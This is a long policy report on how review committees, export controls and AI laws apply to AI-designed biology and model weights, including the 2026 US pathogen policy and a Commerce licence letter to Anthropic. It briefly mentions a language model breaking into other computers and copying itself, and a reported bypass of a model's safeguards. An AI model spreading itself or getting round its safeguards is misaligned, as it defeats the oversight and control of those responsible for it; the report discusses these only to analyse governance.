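Two sentences in the policy deal with AI-designed biology. Under the first, the policy covers proposals that include plans to create or modify an agent that came out of in silico research, if the work would count as DGOF or potential DGOF research. Under the second, purely computational work, including building models and using them to design new biological agents, "is not prohibited by this policy unless it involves an entity of ...".

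Research that is "not prohibited" isn't necessarily "exempt". The policy's definition of life sciences research includes bioinformatics, and universities with federal funding must evaluate all their life sciences research against the definitions. The investigator must consider "informational" and "epistemic" risks as well as biological ones, and the significant consequences in the definition can include an information hazard. A cautious university could conclude that the student's supervisor has to make a written judgement about the model. But DGOF research is research "with a biological agent", and a file of model weights isn't a microorganism or a toxin. This argument against requiring a judgement seems stronger, since the policy has a separate sentence about plans to make the agent. Universities could still interpret the policy differently and set up quite different procedures, at least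 until the agencies' guidance settles the matter.

The "entity of concern" in the policy's exception is a country, an institution or a person. Zimmer (2026), reporting in the New York Times, misreads it as a dangerous germ, such as smallpox. The ban covers life sciences research conducted in a country of concern, or anywhere else outside the United States by an institution or individual of concern. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu, names China as one of the countries affected.

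The exception therefore does not depend on how dangerous the model is. A federally funded project to predict the stability of harmless enzymes becomes ineligible if part of it takes place in a country of concern, while a domestic project that uses a model to design a more transmissible virus, but stops at the design, is not prohibited. This matters for ordinary academic modelling, which often crosses borders. The ban doesn't seem to cover a foreign student working inside the United States, because its wording about individuals concerns research done abroad. But the word "involves" in the computing sentence is looser, and a university would want guidance on it before telling anyone that the ban doesn't apply to them.

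### Testing the rules on the AI-designed viruses

The synthetic virus from Stanford, mentioned at the start, is a good test case because the work went from a computer to living cells. It comes from the same study as the AI-designed bacteriophages of 2025, although it is sometimes taken for a sequel. Bacteriophages, or phages, are viruses that infect bacteria. The team posted the study as a preprint, *Generative design of novel bacteriophages with genome language models*, in September 2025. *Science* published it as *Generative design of bacteriophages with genome language models*, by King, Driscoll and colleagues, on 6 August 2026, nine days after the White House released the policy.

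The researchers, at Stanford and the Arc Institute, started with Evo, the family of DNA models that includes Evo 2, and trained it further on a phage called ΦX174 and about 15,000 of its relatives. By Zimmer's account, the model then generated some 700,000 candidate genomes. The team had 285 of the most promising made as DNA and inserted them into *E. coli* bacteria, where 16 produced working viruses. Some multiplied faster than ΦX174. Scientific American's *AI just created a virus not found in nature* adds that the new phages could kill strains of *E. coli* that had become resistant to the original, which makes them interesting as medicine.

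The work came before the policy, so the last column below is hypothetical.

| Step | Biosafety committee | July 2026 policy |
|---|---|---|
| Training Evo on DNA from across the tree of life | Nothing to review | Not prohibited |
| Further training on ΦX174 and its relatives | Nothing to review | Not prohibited |
| Generating and selecting candidate genomes | Nothing to review | Not prohibited |
| Making 285 genomes and putting them into bacteria | Within its remit | The investigator must judge the work; federal review is unlikely |
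| Growing and comparing the 16 viruses | Within its remit | The investigator must keep judging the work |
| Publishing the paper and the model | Nothing to review | The university must avoid releasing information that compromises national security |

Normally, none of these bodies would see the work before the fourth step. A biosafety committee would ask whether the laboratory could contain a virus of *E. coli*, a routine question with an easy answer. The policy is harder to apply. Its definition of a biological agent covers harm to any living organism, so a phage counts because it kills bacteria. A phage that multiplies faster, or infects strains its ancestor couldn't, arguably shows two of the seven outcomes. The project falls outside the policy because of the other half of the definition, since nobody has suggested how a virus confined to *E. coli* in a dish could do significant harm to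 society. The principal investigator would probably have written "no" on the attestation, with good reason, and the federal body would have seen the work only if it came up in an audit.

The team made the most important safety decision three steps before any review, when it kept viruses that infect humans out of Evo's training data, along with similar viruses of animals, plants and fungi. Moritz Hanke of the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security called this commendable and told Zimmer that the researchers "don't get any guidance from anywhere on what they should be doing". Toby Webster of Sentinel Bio, a nonprofit that works on biotechnology safeguards, makes the same complaint in Scientific American's *Scientists are using AI to design new viruses. Should they be?* and says the field relies on goodwill.

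Suppose a less careful group trained the same kind of model on influenza and asked it for a more transmissible strain. The first three rows of the table would stay the same, but the fourth would change because making the virus would be DGOF research, which no agency could fund. By the time that restriction applied, the group would already have a trained model and a folder of designs. Fine-tuning a model on pathogen data is purely computational research, and Hanke and his colleague Thomas Inglesby point out in a commentary quoted by Scientific American that it can partly undo the protection that comes from leaving such data out. They consider it an open question how easy this is and how much ability it restores.

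Limiting review to laboratory work is defensible if whoever makes the agent is subject to review. Most designs don't work. In the phage study, 269 of the 285 genomes failed, even though the team knew the virus well and had picked them from a far larger pool. The Congressional Research Service notes that a design has no practical effect until somebody makes it and tests it. Physical work is also easier to inspect than files, and a separate federal policy of November 2026 adds checks on orders for synthetic DNA. But once the designs or the weights are public, someone who isn't subject to review could make the agent. Filippa Lentzos, who studies biosecurity at King's College London, told Scientific American that the challenge is to connect the existing rules for laboratories to the new ability to design biology digitally.

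### Committees in Germany, the EU and at Stanford

Germany has committees that could review the student's case as it stands. In 2014 the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main research funder, and the national academy Leopoldina recommended that institutions set up committees for ethics in security-relevant research (KEFs, from the German initials). More than a hundred institutions have since named a committee or a contact person, and a joint DFG and Leopoldina committee supports them.

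A KEF deals with research in any discipline that others could directly misuse to cause serious harm to life and health, the environment, property or peaceful coexistence. This includes research on viruses, software and model weights. Its members come from several fields, and researchers can ask it for advice at any time, including after an unexpected result. The DFG also asks grant applicants to consider such risks and expects a committee's opinion when they are serious.

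A KEF generally only advises, which is a weakness of the arrangement. The German constitution protects freedom of research, and responsibility stays with the scientist. Researchers who don't want a KEF's advice don't have to ask for it. This matters less for someone in the student's position, who wants the advice and mainly needs a committee willing to look at the model.

The European Union reviews the projects it funds. Applicants to its main research programme, Horizon Europe, fill in two questionnaires. The ethics questionnaire includes a section on AI, and the security questionnaire asks whether anyone could misuse the results. Independent experts examine the proposals that raise issues. They can advise against funding or attach conditions that become part of the grant agreement, and they can check a project while it is running. They have more power than a German committee, but only over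 EU-funded projects. Because the two forms are separate, a project may also go to the wrong reviewer. An ethics expert who sees that a project uses AI is likely to think of privacy, bias and human oversight, but a protein model raises none of these issues.

Stanford, where the phage study originated, has its own voluntary model. Its Ethics and Society Review considers how research might affect society, which the Common Rule bars ethics boards from doing. Applicants to participating grant programmes write a short statement of the risks and how they will reduce them. A panel of faculty from different disciplines comments, sometimes over several rounds, and the university releases the money only when the process is complete.

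Bernstein, Levi and colleagues (2021) evaluated the first year of the Ethics and Society Review, which handled 41 proposals to a Stanford AI grant programme. All the proposals concerned AI, so this is one of the few review processes with a real record on the subject. The problems the panel raised most often included dual use, harm to minority groups and unrepresentative data. Of the researchers who answered a survey, 58% thought the review had influenced the design of their project, and all were willing to go through it again. The survey was small (the 95% interval on the 58% runs from 37% to 77%), and researchers who had just received a grant may have been inclined to speak well of the process that released it. Still, the lack of complaints is some evidence in the review's favour, since researchers usually complain about new committees.

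The student's group would have had this kind of review only if its project had applied to a participating programme, and the review would have come before the benchmark run. At that point the proposal described a model of enzyme stability, so the panel would have had little reason to think about toxins.

### Where no committee has jurisdiction

Most of the bodies above have this timing problem because they review plans, and the student has already made a discovery. The July 2026 policy is a partial exception, because its 24-hour rule applies to what turns up during the work. But the policy concerns work with biological agents, so it requires federal notification of an unexpected result in a culture dish but not of one on a computing cluster.

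Which body can review a finding depends at least as much on its subject as on its timing. The US committees cover people and biological materials, but there are no equivalent committees for computer security or general-purpose AI. The table lists the bodies a lab might approach in four situations.

| Finding or plan | Ethics board | Biosafety committee | IRE | German KEF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A protein model scores very well at ranking toxins | No | No | Not required | Yes, if asked |
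| The lab plans to make the top-ranked proteins | No | Usually | Yes, if the harm could be significant | Yes, if asked |
| The lab plans a trial of whether volunteers do better with a model | Yes, to protect the volunteers | Only for the materials they handle | Only if the tasks could produce a more dangerous agent | Yes, if asked |
| A language model can break into other computers and copy itself there | No | No | No | Yes, if asked |

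The last row describes experiments like those of Air and colleagues, whose models spread from one machine to another. If a US university group ran the same experiment, the university's information security office might object to the use of the network, and that could well be the only internal review of the work.

Another gap is expertise, because an IRE needs five people who understand the life sciences but none who knows machine learning. The United States Government names the fields that the federal review body should draw on, including microbiology, clinical medicine, ethics, law enforcement and cybersecurity. AI is not among them, although the body may add other areas. Five biologists could tell the student whether a better ranking of toxins would help anyone make one, but they might not think to ask whether the benchmark's proteins were in her training data. If they were, the rest of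 the discussion could be pointless. A university can easily fix this by inviting a machine-learning researcher to join, since the policy sets only a minimum.

The policy also doesn't stop an IRE from reviewing a model voluntarily. An IRE may be the most suitable existing US committee for the student's case, because it has biologists, rules on conflicts of interest and procedures for keeping sensitive material confidential. Its opinion on a purely computational finding would carry no formal weight. The supervisor should ask at the start what records the committee keeps and who can see them.

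### Too broad already?

Many of the scientists who work under the 2026 policy think it already covers too much, although extending it would be the obvious remedy if it covers too little of AI.

ASM (2026), the professional society of American microbiologists, objects that the definitions are broad, the penalties high, and the line between DGOF and potential DGOF research ambiguous. The policy's wording supports the last objection. Work with a "substantial risk" of a listed outcome is DGOF research and gets no federal money, while work that "could potentially" lead to the same outcome is eligible after review. Elsewhere in the policy, "potential" means a likelihood that experts would call "non-trivial". An investigator therefore has to decide whether the chance of an unwanted mutation is substantial or non-trivial, and she could lose her funding for five years if she gets it wrong.

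The projects already on hold suggest how broadly officials may apply the policy. Huxiu reports that 40 projects paused in 2025 are still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Some antibody research with no direct connection to a pathogen has stopped too. These pauses began under the earlier executive order, before the policy existed, and the agencies may let many of the projects resume once the review system is running. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal, the microbiologists' chief strategy officer, says the country should invest in safe facilities and training rather than risk prohibiting research that helps to detect and treat disease. Another expert, quoted by Infection Control Today (2026), asks what gap a new oversight committee would fill and who would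 choose its members.

The most telling critics of the new policy usually worry about opposite mistakes. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist now at Stanford, has long wanted stricter control of risky pathogen research. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, has warned against impeding useful work on viruses. In 2024, Lipsitch gave the previous policy an A minus and found it much clearer than what came before, and Gronvall was also largely positive (Zimmer and Mueller, 2024). SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*, a digest of a news story in Science, reports Lipsitch's view that the new policy could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive. Gronvall thinks it is meant to discourage any work related to infectious disease.

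ASPR's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research*, a page from the health department's preparedness office, by contrast describes the policy as a single clear standard that replaces several complex and subjective ones. The policy does set a single standard, but whether it is clear depends on guidance that the agencies were still preparing when the critics spoke.

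Some of the vagueness arises because the policy replaces a limited list of pathogens with judgements about the potential consequences of research (Cobb 2026, *Washington Update*), a change that AI makes hard to avoid. Pannu and colleagues want much the same for biological models. A researcher can check a list in advance to see whether she needs permission, but a test based on consequences requires her to predict them. Hanke raises this difficulty at the end of Zimmer's article, asking how anyone can judge the risk of a virus nobody has ever seen.

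Applying the present wording to models would therefore give groups a reason not to test them. Every group that trains a protein model would have to attest, under threat of losing its funding, that the model could not contribute to any of seven broadly worded outcomes. Few could know that without testing for it, and a group that never runs a toxicity benchmark has less to recognise and report. The student's group made its finding by running one. If a rule discouraged such tests, the university would know less about its own models than it does now. A German-style advisory committee avoids this problem because groups can consult it without penalty, but it can do nothing about a group that chooses not to.

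## When do export controls apply?

Export control law can apply to model weights because it covers information as well as goods. It can apply when a lab emails a file of weights abroad, and also when a foreign colleague in the same lab opens one, which matters here because the student's group has members from several countries. She can keep her weights private without a committee's permission, but doing so can change their legal status. The group probably won't need a licence, but it will have to go through several steps to find out.

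### From jurisdiction to a licence

The main US rules are the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers. They apply to goods, software and "technology", which roughly means the information needed to develop, produce or use something. Nearly everything in the United States is "subject to the EAR", and so are most things of American origin elsewhere. This term means that BIS has jurisdiction over an item, whether or not anyone needs a licence for it.

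To find out whether a licence is necessary, the exporter first classifies the item using BIS's Commerce Control List. Each entry on the list has a five-character code (an Export Control Classification Number, or ECCN) and one or more reasons for control, such as chemical and biological weapons. An item that matches no entry is labelled EAR99. The exporter then checks a chart that shows which reasons for control require a licence for which countries. The recipient and purpose also matter, since even an EAR99 item needs a licence if it is going to a weapons programme or to certain blacklisted organisations. Finally, an exception may remove the need for a licence. For example, a professor's laptop is subject to the EAR, but she can normally take it to a conference in Paris without applying for a licence.

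Releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside the United States also counts as an export to that person's own country, known as a deemed export. Permanent residents and refugees don't count as foreign persons, and the rule doesn't cover object code, the compiled form of a program that computers run. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) gives the example of an American in a Manhattan office who shows a Canadian some AI prompts containing controlled biological information, and so exports that information to Canada. Wilful violations of the Export Administration Regulations (EAR) can lead to 20 years in prison, so universities employ export control officers to work out when the rules apply.

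### Published information and fundamental research

Much of what a university produces is outside the EAR. eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines unclassified technology or software as "published" once the public can get it without restrictions on passing it on. Posting it on an open website is enough, and so is sending a manuscript, dataset or algorithm to foreign co-authors, editors or reviewers, provided the sender intends it to become public if the journal accepts it. Some encryption software and ready-to-use computer files for making a gun stay under control even after publication.

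Another exclusion covers unpublished technology and software that come out of fundamental research. BIS's *“Technology” or “software” that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* defines this as research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results are of a kind that researchers ordinarily publish and share broadly, and for which the researchers have accepted no restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. The technology or software is not subject to the EAR if it is "intended to be published", which means that the researchers are free to publish it without restriction. According to BIS's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, it doesn't matter whether a journal ever accepts the work.

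Some reviews before publication don't remove the exclusion. A university may check for patentable inventions if this delays the paper only temporarily. A sponsor may check that the paper doesn't reveal the sponsor's proprietary information. Scientists at federal agencies and federally funded research centres may go through their employer's system for controlling releases.

The exclusion covers the results of research but doesn't automatically cover its inputs, according to Stony Brook University's *Fundamental Research*. The University of California adds that a project may need a licence if it involves a confidentiality agreement covering controlled information. If a lab tests a company's hosted model and receives unreleased details about it under such an agreement, the lab can't treat those details as its own fundamental research.

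The policy behind the exclusion dates from 1985, when President Reagan issued National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189) on federally funded fundamental research at universities and laboratories. UIDP's *Contract Accord 7*, a guide to research contracts between universities and companies, quotes its main rule. If national security requires control over such research, the government must classify it, and may place no other restriction on it except as US statutes provide. The directive protects universities from officials who want to keep research quiet without classifying it, but it offers little help to a lab that thinks its own unclassified result is too dangerous to publish.

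The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), a separate set of rules run by the State Department, apply to military items, including biological agents modified for military purposes, and to the "technical data" needed to make or use them. They have their own exclusions for public information and for fundamental research at US universities. Where the ITAR apply, almost any disclosure to a foreign person needs approval, and the exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia don't cover biological agents. Universities take the ITAR seriously partly because John Reece Roth, a professor at the University of Tennessee, was sentenced to four years in prison after letting Chinese and Iranian graduate students work with restricted data from an Air Force drone project.

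### Why withholding a result can bring it under control

Under a note in the fundamental research rule, once researchers decide to restrict or protect part of their results, the restricted technology or software "becomes subject to the EAR" if it falls within BIS's general jurisdiction. A lab that restricts access to dangerous weights may therefore have to consider the rules each time a foreign member opens them, although posting the same weights for anyone to download would raise no problem under the EAR.

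University guidance supports this reading. Berkeley Lab, for instance, tells its scientists that the exclusion applies only if they intend to publish and there are no restrictions on publication, access or the team's citizenship. Bloomfield and colleagues also note that confidential test results generally don't qualify.

Withheld weights become subject to the EAR, which creates a perverse incentive to publish them, but the incentive is weaker than it sounds because most things subject to the EAR need no licence. If the student spends three weeks checking her result and still means to publish it, the exclusion should continue to apply, because a delay isn't a decision to restrict. A fundamental research result that has been restricted can also qualify again if the restrictions expire or are lifted.

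It is harder to tell how the rule treats a safety review inside the university, because this isn't among the reviews that the rule lists as harmless. If a university committee can only advise, the researchers remain free to publish, but if it can forbid publication, it is less clear whether they are still free to do so. Under the rule, work that researchers voluntarily submit to review by the US government counts as intended for publication when they release it in line with the review and any resulting controls.

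The supervisor can reduce the uncertainty by writing a short, dated note that records what the group intends to publish, what it is holding back, and for how long. The export control officer can then classify only the part being held back. The note has to be true, because falsely claiming an intention to publish a file creates evidence against the lab. Keeping less material also reduces the risk of an accidental export. For example, the student could not accidentally export the ranked list of toxic variants if she had saved only her benchmark score and discarded the list.

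### Which controls could apply to the finding

The entries most likely to matter for biology cover technology for developing or producing listed pathogens and toxins. Bloomfield and colleagues give Nipah virus, the 1918 influenza strain and ricin as examples. Unpublished details of how to produce a listed toxin may well be controlled, though a general account of how a toxin harms cells, which is in any textbook, is not. Export controls can still apply when a model has learned only from public data, because it can combine that data into information that nobody has published.

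Whether sharing this technology requires a licence depends heavily on the recipient's nationality. For much of it, BIS requires no licence for nationals of Australia Group countries. The Australia Group has 43 participants, including most Western allies, that coordinate their controls on chemical and biological materials. For other nationals, the research group would usually have to apply, and a first licence can take a month or more, while the student has three weeks. BIS can also issue multi-year authorisations for named people, which would suit a university that tests models regularly.

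Americans, wherever they are, also need authorisation to provide a service that they know may assist the design or production of biological weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues think this should not cover a researcher who tests a model by getting it to describe steps towards a weapon, but they want BIS to confirm that and to create a licence exception for genuine safety tests. OpenAI made a similar request to the White House in October 2025 and listed export controls among the obstacles to safety testing. Bloomfield and colleagues do see one benefit in the rules. A developer could be responsible if its public model gave controlled information to foreign users, so it has a reason to find out what information the model can provide before releasing it.

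For computer security, the list covers certain software for generating or controlling "intrusion software", as well as technology for developing intrusion software. Intrusion software is, roughly, code that gets past a computer's defences to extract data or make the computer run outside instructions. The technology controls exempt vulnerability disclosure, so a researcher doesn't need a licence to report a flaw to the people responsible for fixing it, or to analyse it with them. For example, if a language model finds a flaw in a German company's product, a US lab can send the company the technical details. The exemption wouldn't cover sending a finished attack tool to a friend in another country.

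None of these entries names model weights. An entry in the AI Diffusion Rule, which BIS issued in January 2025, did. Entry 4E091 covered the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 operations, a threshold that no academic biology model came near. It left out models whose weights were freely available, as Akin's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. The threshold would also have risen whenever someone published a larger open model, according to ArentFox Schiff's *The Parting Blow*. BIS thought the benefits of open weights "currently outweigh the risks", a judgement quoted in *The Open Weight Paradox*, an essay critical of the policy.

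BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that a new rule of 19 November 2026 removed entry 4E091 and most of the rest of the earlier rule. University compliance pages written in early 2025 may still mention the entry. A lab now has to check whether its weights count as software or technology under another heading, but most academic models will probably be classified as EAR99.

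### Four things the group could do with the weights

Suppose the student's result holds up and her supervisor decides to publish the paper but keep the weights private. The group has a doctoral student from Brazil, which is not in the Australia Group, and a partner laboratory in Japan, which is. It also wants a professional tester in Britain to examine the model. The table shows how export controls would apply to each use of the weights if they are EAR99, and in the less likely case that they count as technology for a listed toxin.

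| What the group does | Is it an export? | If the weights are EAR99 | If they are listed toxin technology |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes its mind and posts the weights openly | No, because they are then "published" | No licence | No licence |
| Lets the Brazilian student use them in the lab | A deemed export, if technology or source code reaches her | No licence | Licence needed |
| Sends them to the partner in Japan | Yes | No licence, unless the recipient or purpose is a concern | Usually no licence |
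| Gives the British tester remote access | Traditionally no, if the weights stay where they are | No licence | None for the access, but the outputs need their own check |

Of the acts considered here, only letting a member of the group use the model in the group's own laboratory clearly needs a licence. Posting the weights publicly does not need one, even though nobody can undo it.

In the Brazilian student's case, a lawyer could argue that the weights, as numbers no one can read, resemble object code, which the deemed export rule doesn't cover. But BIS put its short-lived entry for weights in the technology section of the list, which suggests that weights are technology. If the student only types in sequences and reads the rankings, the rankings matter more than the weights, because a ranking could itself be technology.

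If the supervisor still intended to release the weights with the paper, the exclusions would cover all four acts. The group could even send the weights to the Japanese laboratory, as a co-author, if weights count as a "representation of knowledge" under the rule on manuscripts. That broad phrase could plausibly cover them, but the rule dates from 2016, when hardly anyone was thinking about model weights.

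The last row is based on advice BIS gave in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely over the internet is not an export, as long as the user receives no copy of the software or its source code. Much of the cloud computing industry has relied on this view.

### The June 2026 letter

The Commerce Department took a different view of remote access on 12 June 2026, when it sent Anthropic an is-informed letter, a notice that a named party needs an export licence. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before any export or transfer of its Mythos and Fable models, including to any foreign person anywhere, and even to its own foreign employees in the United States. The letter came ten days after an executive order on voluntary cooperation with AI companies.

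The letter followed a report that Amazon researchers had found a way around the safeguards of Claude Fable 5, according to an Anthropic statement published by MLex (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality at short notice. That night it switched off Fable 5 and the more capable Mythos 5 for everyone, as Kahn reported in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (2026). Any academic group in the middle of an experiment with either model lost access to it, whatever country the group was in.

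Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes software for lawyers, sued the government on 23 June. Its product depends on Anthropic's models, and some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. According to Stanciuc's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), the company asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order and called the harm "existential". It argued, among other things, that the order went beyond the powers Congress had granted.

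Three days later the department exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign staff and Anthropic's foreign staff, but only for Mythos 5. On 30 June it dropped the licence requirement for both models. According to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026), Anthropic promised in exchange to look for and address security risks, tell the government about malicious use, and help write standards for later models. The department dropped the requirement a week after Legion sued, so the courts may never rule on the department's theory.

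The department's theory was new in two ways. It treated a model itself as a controlled item, whereas the 2025 rule had covered only weights, and it treated access over the internet as an export, despite the three earlier opinions still on its website. Mayer Brown notes that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that some legislators thought BIS lacked it. The letter relied on a power to put interim controls on emerging technologies and on a rule about foreign military intelligence. That rule is tied to particular countries, such as China and Russia, but the letter covered every foreign person worldwide. Still, the models' reported ability to find and exploit unknown software flaws gave the department a real reason for concern.

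If remote access is an export, a university that runs a private model for its own researchers exports it whenever a foreign student logs in. Greenberg Traurig, another law firm, advised AI developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls on users' nationality (*AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*). Universities often have nationality on file for visas, but the login systems for their shared clusters usually don't use it. Few universities could quickly sort their users by citizenship, and many would object to doing so. A university that received such a letter would probably turn the model off, as Anthropic did.

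There is no sign that a university will receive such a letter, and an academic protein model would be an odd target. The June letter bound only Anthropic, and BIS has not turned the letter's reasoning into a general rule. In November 2026, BIS acted on remote access by requiring licences for advanced chips bound for overseas data centres that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese and certain other companies (BIS, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors*, 2026).

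A university that did receive a letter could not rely on the fundamental research exclusion for a model it has chosen to withhold. The military intelligence rule covers items "subject to the EAR", and research results fall outside that category only if they are intended for open publication. The June theory therefore strengthens the perverse incentive, because the government could use the rule against a lab that keeps dangerous weights on its own server but not against one that has posted them. Khawam argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (2026) that export controls can still help with open models, but only at the right chokepoints, since developers lose control once the weights are public.

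### Europe, Britain and the Fouchier case

The European Union's 2021 dual-use regulation uses a similar list, with many of the same codes, but exempts research on different grounds. Its controls on technology don't apply to information already in the public domain or to "basic scientific research", meaning work done mainly to learn about fundamental principles and not primarily aimed at a practical goal. A European lab can therefore keep basic research private without bringing it under the controls, but it may need a licence to send controlled details of applied research abroad, even if it plans to publish them soon. The student's project, a tool for making enzymes more stable, sounds applied.

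The EU has no general deemed export rule. Controls depend mainly on whether information leaves the EU, by email or by making a file available to someone outside, not on who sees it in the laboratory. The exceptions concern weapons. Authorities can require a licence for an unlisted item by telling the exporter that it may be for a weapon of mass destruction, and the rules on technical assistance for such weapons can cover help given to a visitor from outside the EU.

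In September 2021 the European Commission issued a non-binding recommendation that research organisations set up internal compliance programmes. It covers leadership commitment, named people responsible for export control, training, screening of projects and partners, record-keeping, and physical and information security. Germany's export office, BAFA, has a similar manual for academia.

Britain kept the same two exemptions after leaving the EU. They don't override controls on weapons of mass destruction, according to the government's guidance for academics. A researcher who knows or has been told that unlisted technology may end up in such a weapon may need a licence to share it, even on an ordinary video call. Under the Academic Technology Approval Scheme, students and researchers from many countries also need clearance before they can get a British visa to work in certain sensitive subjects.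 This is simpler for a supervisor than the US system because the government has checked the person in advance, but that check can't have covered a capability discovered later.

The best-known test of the European rules began in 2011, when Ron Fouchier and colleagues at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam made a form of H5N1 bird flu that could spread through the air between ferrets. While US advisers were discussing whether the details should be published, the Dutch government told Fouchier that he needed an export licence to send his manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, because it contained technology concerning a listed pathogen and would leave the EU.

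Fouchier thought the demand amounted to censorship. He at first said he would submit the paper without an export licence, but then applied for one under protest. The government granted it in April 2012, and the paper came out in June.

Erasmus went to court to establish that Fouchier had never needed an export licence, arguing that the work was exempt because it was basic research and its methods were already public. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem ruled for the government, reading both exemptions narrowly because the regulation exists to stop the spread of weapons. The European Society for Virology protested to the European Commission that the ruling could affect many other papers. In July 2015, after three years of litigation, the appeal court in Amsterdam threw out the judgment on procedural grounds, without deciding whether Fouchier had needed a licence or how the exemptions should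 be read.

The Fouchier case showed that a government can use the dual-use rules to require its approval before a paper is published. Dutch officials gave that approval within weeks. In the United States, Fouchier could have sent the same manuscript to a foreign journal without a licence under the EAR, because he intended to publish it. The Dutch approach avoids the American incentive to publish quickly, but it lets officials decide in private, perhaps under political pressure, whether a scientist may submit a paper.

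### Are weights a form of speech?

A US law requiring a licence to post model weights would face a constitutional challenge. The First Amendment makes it very hard for the government to require permission before publication. Such a requirement is called a prior restraint.

The closest precedents come from encryption. In the 1990s the government told Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, that he needed an export licence to publish an encryption program he had written. A federal appeals panel ruled in 1999 that source code can be expression and that the licensing scheme was an unconstitutional prior restraint. The court withdrew the opinion to rehear the case, and the government then relaxed its rules, so the ruling never became final. Another appeals court agreed in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code. *The Open Weight Paradox* treats these protections as a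 legal limit on controlling open models.

Commentators disagree about whether this reasoning applies to model weights. Programmers read source code and use it to explain ideas to one another, but they don't read weights, which can consist of a billion numbers. Rozenshtein argues in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) that weights function mainly as instructions to a machine. An essay on the legal site Lawfare argues instead that language models are a form of "pure speech" because they are models of human expression. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* replies that a chatbot's outputs are not messages from one person to another, although it accepts that some laws on weights could be unconstitutional.

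Even people who doubt that model weights are speech see difficulties with licensing them. Mark and Scher, in *Governing AI R&D* (2025), think the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights, yet they conclude that restricting open release would be an administrative prior restraint. Vagle's *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (2026) leaves open whether weights are speech but recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system. In older film censorship cases, such protections included a quick decision and prompt court review. The June letter to Anthropic came with neither, though it concerned a closed product, not a publication.

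The claim that a model is speech looks weaker for the student's model than for a chatbot, since proteins are not human expression. But her scientific paper describing the model is plainly speech, so a court might accept a licence requirement for the weights and reject one for the paper.

For now, the EAR do not cover model weights that anyone can download, because they count as "published." BIS could try to change that by adding an exception, as it has for files that a machine can use directly to make a firearm or its frame or receiver. A similar exception for model weights would have to define which abilities make a model dangerous enough, and somebody would have to test for them before release.

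## Whom must the lab tell, and whom should it tell?

Export controls limit whom the student may give her model to, but they don't require her to tell anyone what she has found, and hardly any other law does. Lawmakers in the United States and Europe wrote reporting duties for AI developers with the largest companies in mind. A university lab can usually choose whom to tell, and the best choice is normally whoever can reduce the danger.

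### Why the frontier AI laws miss most universities

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA, a database of AI laws (*California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025), it applies to anyone who trains a "frontier model", meaning a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. A foundation model is trained on broad data, designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. These developers must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. Those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also write and follow a safety framework.

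The law has no exemption for academic institutions, as the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) points out. The revenue threshold wouldn't exclude a large research university either, since many take in billions of dollars a year. Universities fall outside the law because they don't reach its computing threshold. Training even the DNA model Evo 2 took only about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fiftieth of the threshold, and it isn't a general-purpose model anyway. If a lab fine-tunes a company's open model, the company's computing doesn't seem to count toward the lab's total, because the definition of a frontier developer refers to the computing power that the developer itself has used or intends to use.

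New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in amended form on 27 March 2026, copies these thresholds but has an academic exemption. It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), exempts accredited colleges and universities in the state "to the extent" that they do academic research on AI models. A New York university that sold access to a frontier model could therefore lose the exemption, which doesn't cover universities in other states. Illinois has also enacted a frontier AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

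The European Union's AI Act sets a lower threshold. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 operations, and the European Commission can also designate smaller models. Apertus, an open language model that two Swiss federal universities released in 2025, came close to the threshold, with between 6 and 7 × 10^24 operations. The Act's research exemption covers only models developed and put into service solely for science, so it may not help a lab that posts its weights for anyone to use, including companies. The student's protein model would still be outside the systemic-risk rules because it isn't general-purpose.

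| Law | Whom it binds | Deadline for reporting an incident | Research exemption | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with extra duties above $500 million in revenue | 15 days, or 24 hours if someone's life or safety is in imminent danger | None | In force |
| New York RAISE Act | The same | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent danger | New York colleges and universities, for academic research | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
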